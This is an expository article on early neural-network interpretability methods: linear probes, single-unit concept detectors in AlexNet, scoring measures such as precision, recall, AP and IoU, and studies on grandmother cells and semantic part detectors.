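# Linear probes and concept-detector units: early methods for finding concepts inside neural networks

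## Units, concepts and the claim that a unit detects something

Linear probes and concept-detector units are two approaches to finding human concepts inside a neural network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a finished network to test whether that activity carries a given piece of information. A concept-detector unit is a single component of the network that responds to one thing with an everyday name, such as a lamp, a wheel or the colour red. Both ideas were developed around networks that classify photographs, before Bau, Zhou and colleagues published *Network Dissection* in 2017, which introduced an automatic way to score every component of such a network against a long list of concepts.

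A designer chooses a network's layout, and a training algorithm then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of photographs. The labels give each output a name, but nothing in this procedure specifies what the components in between should respond to. People therefore have to look for concepts in those components after training, by experiment.

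### What a convolutional network computes

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across this grid. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight in the filter by the number beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. In an example from Georgia Tech lecture slides, a filter of 5 × 5 pixels and three colours (75 weights) fits into an image of 32 × 32 pixels at 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28 × 28 grid of sums, called the filter's activation map. Many networks then replace every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU.

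The next layer applies its filters to these activation maps instead of the colours, so they can respond to combinations of the patterns below. Between some layers, max pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers are fully connected. Each neuron there takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below and gives a single number, which isn't tied to a position in the image.

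AlexNet, the network in most of the studies that matter here, follows this plan. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described it in 2012. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to choose among 1,000 categories. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin: the right label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network has five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and 60 million weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained the same architecture a second time, on 2.4 million photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The sizes are the same in both versions:

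| Layer | Units | Positions in each map | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional, after pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| Second convolutional, after pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| Third convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| Fourth convolutional | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| Fifth convolutional, after pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 |
| Sixth and seventh (fully connected) | 4,096 each | 1 | whole image |

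The receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect a unit's value at one position. It grows from layer to layer. A first-layer filter is 11 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels at a time. Pooling then takes the maximum over three neighbouring positions in each direction, so one pooled value depends on a region 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. By the third layer, neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart, so a filter three positions wide widens the field from 67 pixels to 67 + 2 × 16 = 99. After the fifth layer the field spans 195 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, so a strong response at one position could in principle come from almost anything in the picture.

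The number of "neurons" in AlexNet depends on the definition. Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position of every map separately, which gives 43,264 neurons in the fifth layer (256 × 13 × 13). Studies of single units count 256, because all 169 positions of a map apply the same weights and so respond to the same pattern in different places. A unit in this sense is one filter with its whole map or, in a fully connected layer, one neuron. To get a single number per unit for each image, a study can take the largest value in the unit's map. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) did this for the fifth layer, turning each image into a list of 256 numbers.

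### What "this unit detects lamps" can mean

Zhou and colleagues reported that some units in the scene-trained AlexNet detect lamps, although the network was trained only on scene labels. The claim that a unit detects lamps can mean at least three things: that a lamp is usually present when the unit responds strongly, that the unit usually responds strongly when a lamp is present, or that the network relies on the unit to recognise something.

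A unit can respond only to a concept, respond to most instances of it, or influence later layers without doing all three. For example, a unit that responds only to pleated lampshades is nearly always right as a lamp detector but misses most lamps. One that responds to every bright patch detects most lamps, but also responds to windows, white shirts and the moon. Even if a unit matched lamps perfectly, the later layers could give its output almost no weight.

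Precision and recall measure how closely the unit's responses match the presence of a lamp. Both require a threshold above which the unit counts as responding. Precision is the share of the unit's responses that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's instances that the unit responds to. If 50 of 1,000 test images contain a lamp and the unit responds to 20 images, 16 of them with lamps, its precision is 16/20 = 0.80 and its recall is 16/50 = 0.32. Lowering the threshold so that the unit responds to 100 images, 45 of them with lamps, reduces precision to 0.45 and raises recall to 0.90.

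A gallery of the images that activate a unit most strongly is therefore evidence of little besides the unit's precision at a very high threshold. Agrawal and colleagues point out that even if a unit's ten strongest images all show cats, its response to all other cats is still unknown.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test images, which makes figures from different image sets hard to compare. For example, a set of 100,000 images might include 100 that show lamps, about the proportion for one category among ImageNet's thousand. A unit that responds to 90 of the lamp images and 1% of the others produces 90 hits and 999 false alarms, so its recall is 0.90 and its precision is about 0.08. If half the images showed lamps and the unit's response rates stayed the same, its precision would be close to 0.99.

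Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold. All the images are ranked by the unit's response, and AP is the mean of the precisions at each rank where a lamp appears. With three lamps, at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/10, and the AP is 0.77. A unit scores 1 only if it ranks every image with a lamp above every image without one. A unit that ranks images at random scores roughly the share of images that contain a lamp, which is 0.05 when 50 images in 1,000 have one. An AP of 0.3 can therefore be far above chance but still far from reliable detection.

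All of this treats an image as a whole. Intersection over union (IoU) also takes account of where the response falls, and it needs images in which someone has outlined the concept. It is the area where the unit's active region and the concept's region overlap, divided by the area that either one covers. If the active region is 100 pixels, the lamp 80 and the overlap 60, the two together cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Counted in pixels, the precision here is 0.60 and the recall 0.75, and the three quantities obey a fixed relation:

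1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

IoU can never exceed the smaller of the other two measures. A low IoU alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to too much or too little.

These numbers don't measure whether the rest of the network uses the unit. They come from recording the unit's output and comparing it with labels, and the comparison would give the same result if the rest of the network ignored the unit. To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, for example, they set the unit's output to zero and measure what the network can no longer do.

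In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) consider it a matter of terminology how high a unit's scores must be for it to count as a "detector". They are right that no experiment can settle the definition. One could require perfect scores, or only that recall and precision both exceed one half, meaning that the unit responds to more than half of the category's images and more often to that category than to everything else combined. The number of detectors in a network depends on this choice, so a count means little without the criterion.

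### Local codes, distributed codes and the grandmother cell

A unit with perfect precision and recall for lamps would be a local code for lamps, because its value alone would show whether a lamp is present. AlexNet's output layer is local by design, with one unit for each of the 1,000 categories. In a distributed code, many units represent the concept together. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as needing a group of features, rather than a single feature, to tell the categories apart.

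A distributed code can represent more things than a local code, but it can become ambiguous when several things appear at once. Four units that are either on or off can represent four things in a local code and up to sixteen in a distributed one, where each pattern of on and off can have its own meaning. If units 1 and 2 together mean lamp, 3 and 4 mean bed, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 4 mean table, then a room with a lamp and a bed switches on all four units, and so does a room with a chair and a table. Gale and colleagues describe this problem, the "superposition catastrophe", as a possible reason why some networks that hold several words in memory at once develop local codes. AlexNet has to name only one object per image, so this reason may not apply to it.

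Whether a code counts as local also depends on the concept. A unit for lamps is a local code for lamps, but it is also part of a distributed code for bedrooms, along with units for beds and cabinets. Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes in this sense.

Neuroscientists had been arguing over the same alternatives since the 1960s. They call the extreme local case a grandmother cell, which *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as the sight of one's grandmother. In ensemble coding, the other extreme, one cell responds somewhat to wrinkles, another to white hair, and only the pattern across the group identifies her. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed cells of the first kind in 1967, calling them "gnostic" neurons. The popular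 name came from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, about a fictional surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a man's mother and removes them all. The patient still understands what a mother is but doesn't know that he had one.

Lettvin's surgeon tests whether the brain uses the cells, and critics have taken that question seriously. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, a 2016 paper, points out that no one has reported a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and counts this against grandmother cells having any causal role. The argument has some force, but less than it seems to. On Gross's account there may be many grandmother cells for the same grandmother, so a patient who lost one or two might still recognise her, and a brain injury is unlikely to destroy exactly the cells that share a response. The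 same problem arises when someone ablates one of several lamp units in a network.

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) later reported very selective neurons in people, which responded to strikingly different pictures of the same person or thing. The best known responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, this neuron did not respond when she stood next to Brad Pitt, which counts as a miss for an Aniston detector, but did respond to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow alone, which counts as a false alarm.

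The term "grandmother cell" never became precise in neuroscience. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that writers used it both for a cell that responds to one particular grandmother and for a cell that responds to grandmothers in general. Work on image networks adopted the general sense and made it testable. For Agrawal and colleagues, a grandmother cell for cats is a unit that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else, which they take to mean a high AP. Gale and colleagues reserve the term for units that respond more strongly to every image of the category than to any image outside it, which means an AP of exactly 1.

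### Kinds of evidence, 2009 to 2017

- In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues computed artificial images that drive a chosen unit as high as possible, to learn what input the unit responds to most.
- Around the time of AlexNet, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled images and tested single units on pictures of known categories, to learn whether a selective unit can arise without labels.
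- In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images of single units with the top images of random weighted combinations of units. At issue was whether a single unit is a special place to look at all.
- Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in work published in 2014, traced strong responses back to the pixels behind them, to show which part of an image excites a unit.
- Also in 2014, Agrawal and colleagues computed the AP of each unit on labelled objects, to learn whether any unit covers a whole category, and how many units a classifier needs if none does.
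- In the same year Zhou and colleagues had people name what a unit's top images share, to learn which concepts a person would see in the units.
- In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on whole layers, to measure how much a linear classifier can read from all the units of a layer together.
- In 2017 Bau and colleagues computed the IoU between each unit's active regions and outlined concepts, to learn which concept, if any, each unit matches best.

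## People naming units from the images that excite them most

The obvious way to guess what a unit responds to is to look at the images that excite it most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described the problems with this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Someone has to decide how many images to keep for each unit and then work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image causes the response, and it's hard to tell by eye which part. So they also computed an artificial image for each unit, a method they called activation maximisation.

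The method looks for the image x* that solves

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, with the network's weights held fixed, and ‖x‖ is the image's overall magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Without the limit ρ, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random pixels. Each step calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and rescales the image so that ‖x‖ matches the average for the training images. The search stops when the activation has nearly stopped rising.

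Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) or patches of natural photographs (12 × 12). For a given unit, nine searches from different random starts mostly arrived at roughly the same picture, and each picture excited mainly the unit it came from. Some of the third-layer pictures looked like distorted digits, and others showed corners. But on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer arrived at the same picture, and AlexNet's images have more than a hundred times as many pixels. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes a later version in which the search runs through a second network that has learned to generate natural-looking images. The results look almost real, which makes them easier to name, but some of what a viewer recognises may come from the generator rather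 than the unit.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, kept the real images and looked for the part of each one that contributed most to a unit's response. They do this by running the network backwards. They take one strong response, set every other value in that layer to zero, and pass it down layer by layer to the pixels. Max pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they record those positions on the way up and put the values back there on the way down. At each layer they also set negative values to zero and apply the original filters in flipped form. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most stand out.

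Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed the image patterns behind each unit's nine strongest responses in a network close to AlexNet. The reconstructions for one fifth-layer unit show that it responds to grass in the background, though the nine image patches seem to have little else in common. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have named the unit after a foreground object or failed to name it. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and found that a unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region in its reconstruction. The strongest response in a layer doesn't always determine the output, however. In one photograph, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to faces, while the network's confidence in the correct category depended on the dog.

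In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) took about 10 million rectangles that a separate algorithm had marked as possible objects, ranked them by one unit's activation, removed near-duplicates and showed the top 16. They printed six of the 256 fifth-layer units as a representative sample. These included units for people, text and red blobs, and one that is hard to give a single name because it responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to object classes with a distributed code for shape, texture, colour and material.

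In all of this work, the researchers themselves decided what the pictures showed. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, because the people inspecting the pictures are usually the ones who developed the method. Zhou and colleagues had partly addressed this in the study that found the lamp detectors, by paying strangers to name the units and by covering whole layers instead of a selection.

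### One network for objects and one for scenes

Zhou and colleagues chose scenes because the parts of a scene have names. A network that recognises faces may well combine parts of faces, but dividing a face into pieces that nobody has a word for could work as well as dividing it into eyes, noses and mouths. A bedroom, however, consists of objects such as a bed, a lamp and a side table in a fairly loose arrangement. If a scene network builds its answer from meaningful parts, a person should be able to recognise them.

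Zhou and colleagues compared the scene-trained AlexNet with the one trained on ImageNet's objects. The object network's top prediction was correct for 57.4% of test images. The scene network, which chose among 205 categories from the Places dataset, scored 50.0%. They then ran about 200,000 new images through both networks, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and selected the 100 that produced the most total activation in each layer. The networks hardly differed in the second layer, where 55 of the 100 images were of objects for the object network and 47 for the scene network. By the seventh layer, the figures were 78 and 24.

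Before looking at single units, the researchers tested whether the scene network's classifications depend on objects at all. They used photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined and named the objects. They deleted one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. The last correctly classified version contains roughly the minimum needed to recognise the scene. In these versions, the bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of art galleries and bookcases in 96% of bookstores.

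This is good evidence that the network as a whole relies on the part of the image where the bed is, because the researchers changed the image and saw the answer change. It isn't evidence for a bed unit, because the same result could come from hundreds of units that each respond to some edge, fold or texture of the bedding.

### Finding the region that excites a unit

The main procedure is easiest to follow through unit 13 in the fifth layer of the scene network. Bau and colleagues later used this unit as their opening example of a lamp detector.

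Zhou and colleagues recorded the unit's activation on all 200,000 images and kept the images with the highest values. A fifth-layer unit can in theory respond to a region 195 pixels wide, which covers most of the room in a picture of a bedroom. To find which part of the image the unit was responding to, they covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with random values, recorded the new activation, moved the patch by 3 pixels and repeated this until they had covered the whole image. This produced about 5,000 altered copies of each image. For a lamp unit, a patch over the lampshade should change the activation much more than a patch over the wallpaper.

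The changes form a map for each image. The researchers shifted each map so that the point of strongest response lay at the centre, then averaged the maps for the unit's top images. The average is the unit's measured receptive field. The measured fields turned out to be far smaller than the theoretical ones, especially in the higher layers (all sizes are in pixels per side):

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
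|---|---|---|---|
| First, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Fourth | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Fifth, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

A square 72 pixels wide has 14% of the area of one 195 pixels wide. A strong response in the fifth layer therefore usually comes from a region about the size of a piece of furniture, which makes it more plausible that such units respond to objects. The 72-pixel figure may be somewhat too low, because if either of two things in an image is enough to excite a unit, covering one of them changes little and the method misses both. The sizes also vary within the layer by about 20 pixels either way.

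Zhou and colleagues used the size of the region to cut each top image down to the parts where the unit's activation exceeded a threshold. People looking at unit 13's images then saw the area around the lamp instead of the whole bedroom. This deals with one of the problems that Erhan and colleagues had described, without needing a backward pass through the network.

### The workers' task

The naming took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each unit a worker saw 60 of these cut-down top images and had three things to do:

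1. Write down the theme that the images share, in the worker's own words.
2. Mark the images that don't fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six types: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

Zhou and colleagues also included three images to which the unit responded very negatively. Workers couldn't submit the task unless they marked these images as misfits. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which reuses the labels, three people independently described each unit and said how confident they were. The most common description became the label, or the one given with the most confidence if they disagreed.

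Unit 13 was given the label "lamps", the type "object" and a precision of 84%, meaning that 84% of its top images fitted the label. In the same layer, precision was 96% for a legs unit, 93% for an ocean unit, 70% for a pool-table unit and 54% for a shrub unit. When Zhou and colleagues compared types across layers, they used only units with precision above 75%, which was around 60% of the units in each layer. This excluded the pool-table unit, although most of its top images do show pool tables.

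Precision here means only the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that fit the name a worker made up after seeing those same images. A broad name therefore tends to score higher than a narrow one. "Lamps" covers a desk lamp, a floor lamp and a chandelier, but a worker who had written "desk lamps" would have had to reject two of them. The 84% for unit 13 depends on the worker's choice of name as well as on how the unit responds.

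Other people usually accept these names. Bau and colleagues showed new raters the top images of the scene network's units along with the original labels. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted the labels for 194 of the 256 units, and a second group accepted 91% of those 194. In the first layer, the raters accepted 57 of 96, and the second group accepted 82% of those. People seem to agree more readily on names for objects, such as lamps, than on names for patterns of lines.

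People can also agree on a name and miss a simpler description. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018), a doctoral thesis that retells the study, mentions a fourth-layer unit that people labelled "windows". The automatic method of Bau and colleagues matched it to a chequered texture. A façade full of windows is chequered, so the top images alone may not be enough to decide between the two descriptions.

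### What the units responded to

The labels changed with depth in both networks. Lines and colours were most common in the first two layers, and objects and scenes in the fourth and fifth. The object network had more units for parts of objects, with a peak around the fourth layer, while the scene network had more units for whole objects. This fits the idea that each network builds its categories from smaller components, with objects built from parts and scenes from objects. The scene network's larger number of object detectors is still striking, because it was never trained on object labels.

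Published counts of the object-detecting units in the scene network differ slightly. In the conference version of the study, Zhou and colleagues wrote that 115 of the network's 256 fifth-layer units do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later set of slides by Zhou, gives 151, compared with 59 in the object network. The most likely explanation is that the definition of "object" changed slightly. The classes the thesis lists for this layer include grass and roads, which the workers' instructions give as examples of regions and surfaces. The totals probably also include some units below the 75% threshold, because only about 154 units in the layer would have passed it across all six types. With either count, the scene network has more than twice as many object units as the object network.

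Several units often responded to the same class. Six units in the scene network responded to lamps, each to a different kind, so unit 13 detects only some lamps and should be expected to miss many when tested on all kinds. Nine units responded to people, at different sizes or doing different things, and 15 to buildings. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as legs and bodies (a first version of the study counted 23 for dogs and their parts together). This is less surprising given how many of ImageNet's categories are animals.

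Zhou and colleagues considered two explanations for why the units detected these objects and not others. The units might correspond to the objects that appear most often in scenes, or to those most useful for telling scenes apart. They checked both explanations on 8,220 SUN photographs from the same 205 scene categories, after matching the workers' labels to SUN's object names by hand. To measure usefulness, they calculated how well each object class identifies each scene category, then counted the categories for which each class was the best clue. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with usefulness (0.84) than with frequency (0.54).

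Walls, for example, are the most common objects in SUN, but they don't help much in telling a kitchen from an office because nearly every indoor scene has them. The higher correlation makes sense for a network that learned only to tell scenes apart. I would not rely on its exact value, though, since most objects have few units or none, and a handful of classes like buildings can raise or lower it.

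### Checking the labels against outlined objects

The same SUN photographs allowed a test that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the top images. Zhou and colleagues treated a labelled unit's active region as a guess at where the object is and compared it with the outlines. They illustrate the results with eight objects:

| Object | AP | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
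| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the performance of many units as very high and take it as strong evidence that the units detect these objects. This is a fair assessment of the bed unit, but it overstates the case for the wardrobe unit, even allowing for how rare wardrobes are.

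The IoU values are low even for beds, partly because a fifth-layer map has only 6 × 6 positions and can't trace an outline closely. The threshold also affects the values. Suppose that 80% of the bed unit's active area fell on beds. An IoU of 24.6% would then mean that the active area covered only about 26% of the bed area. A unit that responds to pillows and headboards could produce numbers like these and still be very useful for recognising bedrooms.

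Workers labeled unit 13 "lamps", while the matching category in SUN was the narrower "desk lamp". Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector of table lamps. The name matters little to someone browsing the top images, but it changes which lamps count as misses.

### Why people did the naming, and what they could not see

Zhou and colleagues relied on people because no image collection had labels for everything from edges and colours to whole scenes. Even a very large collection would have lacked some of the concepts they needed. One of their examples is a unit that responds to the top two-thirds of a face, a region a person can spot at once but nobody would think to outline in advance. Letting people describe the images in their own words also meant that the answers weren't limited to concepts the researchers expected.

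Labelling units this way takes a great deal of labour. The five convolutional layers of one AlexNet contain 1,376 units. If three workers judge each of 60 images per unit, two such networks require almost half a million judgements, and every newly trained network needs a fresh set. Zhou says in his slides that labelling units by hand doesn't scale.

People are good at finding themes, which is a more basic problem. The study didn't ask workers to name images chosen by something other than a unit, such as a random mixture of units, so it is unclear how often they would have found a convincing theme anyway. The planted images exposed careless workers, but not cases where a careful worker saw a pattern that had little to do with the unit.

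Nor did anyone in this study switch off a bed unit to see whether bedrooms became harder to recognise.

A gallery of top images also can't show a unit's recall, the share of a category's images that the unit responds to. If 5,000 of the 200,000 images contained a lamp, the 50 or so lamp images among unit 13's top images would be only 1% of the lamp images. The SUN test partly measures recall, but only for units that already had a name. To measure it for any unit, researchers have to start from labelled objects and test every unit against them.

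## Single units tested against annotated objects and parts

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, ran a test of this kind on faces to find out whether a network could learn a face detector from unlabelled pictures. They trained it on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, with an added penalty that keeps most units inactive for any one image. It had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. Unlike AlexNet, it doesn't reuse a filter across positions, so each unit is a single neuron tied to one region of the image.

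The test set contained 13,026 photographs of faces and 23,974 other pictures from ImageNet. For every neuron, the researchers tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from the rest. They repeated this for human bodies and cat faces, with about the same share of positive images. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly:

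| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 training patches used as filters | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold on the test images, which inflates the result. But they gave the baselines the same advantage, and the best neuron of the untrained network still reached only 67.0%. The faces and the other pictures also came from different collections, so a neuron could score well by responding to a difference in photographic style. In a control experiment that makes this less likely, the researchers removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face, and the best neuron's accuracy fell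 to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best patch.

An accuracy of 81.7% on 37,000 images means about 6,770 errors, but it doesn't show how many were missed faces and how many were false alarms. At one extreme, if all were missed faces, the neuron would have perfect precision and 48% recall. At the other, if all were false alarms, it would have perfect recall and 66% precision.

### Why a detector needs both precision and recall

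Agrawal and colleagues raised the issue of recall in response to studies that characterised units by the images that excite them most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a small example that shows why neither precision nor recall is enough by itself. A unit responds to pets, and the test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to the dogs and the cat. Four possible labels for it get these scores:

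| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and recall can't distinguish it from the overly narrow "dog" and "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's response.) They turned the example into a general check on scoring methods: a good score should fall both when they randomly delete half of a correct concept's labels and when they add extra ones. Scores that use only the images that activate a unit most strongly fail this check, including the precision that Zhou and colleagues calculated from their workers' answers. IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is essentially AP, both pass.

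### Looking for grandmother cells in AlexNet

Agrawal and colleagues also used AP. Their data came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects of 20 classes. They fed the contents of each box to AlexNet, so that units would respond to the object and not its surroundings, and took the maximum of each fifth-layer map. For every class, they ranked all the objects by the response of each of the 256 units, computed the AP, and examined the five units with the highest AP. If this layer has a grandmother cell for cats, that unit should have the highest AP for cats.

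Agrawal and colleagues found strong single units for bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most other classes, even the best unit's precision dropped sharply at modest levels of recall, though the images that activated it most could still look convincing. The team set no numerical cut-off for "grandmother-cell-like", so the list of four classes is their judgment from the precision-recall curves. A unit could qualify without coming close to the perfect separation that Gale and colleagues later required.

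Researchers have since applied the same test to other kinds of network. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), for example, ranks sentences by the activation of each unit in a language model and uses the AP of each ranking to select units for a concept.

Agrawal and colleagues next asked how many units a class needs if one isn't enough. For each class they trained a linear classifier, which gives every unit a weight and adds up the weighted activations. They ranked the units by the size of their weights, kept only the top one, two, three, five, ten and so on, and trained a new classifier on each subset. They recorded how many units it took to reach half, and then 90%, of the AP that all 256 units achieve together. These are some of the results for the network trained only on ImageNet:

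| Class | Units for half of the full AP | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median number of units needed to reach 90% across all 20 classes is 40. Even the person class, which has the best case for a grandmother cell, needs 15. The exact counts depend on the selection method. A unit with a large weight may duplicate one already in the subset, so a better search might find a smaller subset. Only far smaller counts would change the conclusion that most classes have a distributed code in this layer.

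Agrawal and colleagues also took the 50 most important units for each class and counted how many each pair of classes shared. Two such sets would share about 20% of their units by chance. The overlap was generally small, although related classes shared more. The researchers took this as more evidence for a distributed code, although the result is harder to interpret. Each class does have its own group of units, but a code in which each group is used mainly for one class is closer to a local code than one in which every unit contributes to every class.

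The seventh layer, the last before the output, also needed many units for most classes. But after fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a new task (here the 20 PASCAL classes), one seventh-layer unit was enough to reach half of the full AP in 18 of the 20 classes. To reach 90% of the full AP, people and cars needed two units each and sofas needed 40. It is not surprising that these units correspond to the classes the network was just trained on, since they are one step away from the output.

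To compare whole layers, Agrawal and colleagues used a different measure, based on entropy. They choose a threshold, collect every position in every map where the unit's activation exceeds it, and note the class of the object in each of those images. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the classes among these strong responses, the class entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy H is zero when all the strong responses come from one class. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.72 if 80% come from cats and 20% from dogs, and 4.32 if they are spread evenly over 20 classes. The researchers compute H at every threshold and take the area under the curve, so a smaller area means a more selective unit.

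By this measure, selectivity rose steadily from the first layer to the seventh. Fine-tuning made the sixth and seventh layers more selective but hardly changed the first five. In a variant that uses only the maximum of each map, the fifth layer changed too. However, entropy, like a gallery, doesn't show how much of a class a unit covers. A unit that responds only to white cats would have an entropy of zero, even though it misses all other cats. Rising selectivity in the higher layers is therefore compatible with the finding that few units cover a whole class.

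### Turning units into detectors of parts

A unit that fails as a cow detector might still detect cows' heads well. Several studies had suggested that units respond to parts such as wheels and faces, but their evidence was mostly a few strong responses. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* using PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of objects pixel by pixel. They merged some categories and dropped very small or rare parts, which left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to detect objects in PASCAL photographs.

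Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treated every local peak in a unit's activation map as a detection, with the activation at the peak as its score. A unit's receptive field in the fifth layer is a large square that covers most of the object, so it is a poor bounding box for an ear or a leg. They therefore trained a box regressor for each pair of unit and part. The regressor uses a linear formula to compute a new centre, width and height from the peak's position and the nine activations in and around it. They fitted the formula to peaks that fell inside a real example of the part, giving strong peaks more influence. They counted a detection as correct if its corrected box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with an outlined part.

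They reasoned that a unit that always responds at the same place relative to a part should count as detecting it, even if the unit's receptive field is the wrong shape. They also made the tests easier. When testing for cow heads, they showed the network only cows, cropped from the photograph and enlarged, and they used images from the network's own training set. If few part detectors appeared under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect more under harder ones.

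They also tested groups of units, because one unit might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle. A group's detections are those of all its members combined. The 256 units can form far too many groups to test them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random groups of about five units each, calculates the AP of each group, and forms the next 200 by recombining the better ones and making random changes. After 100 rounds it returns the best group. Ten runs for car wheels gave almost identical APs, so the search seems reliable.

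The results for some of the parts, as AP in per cent, were:

| Part | Best first-layer unit | Best fifth-layer unit | Best fifth-layer group (number of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 (25) |
| Horse, torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 (29) |
| Person, head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 (1) |
| Cat, head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 (10) |
| Aeroplane, body | 17.7 | 29.3 | 46.3 (49) |
| Cow, head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 (34) |
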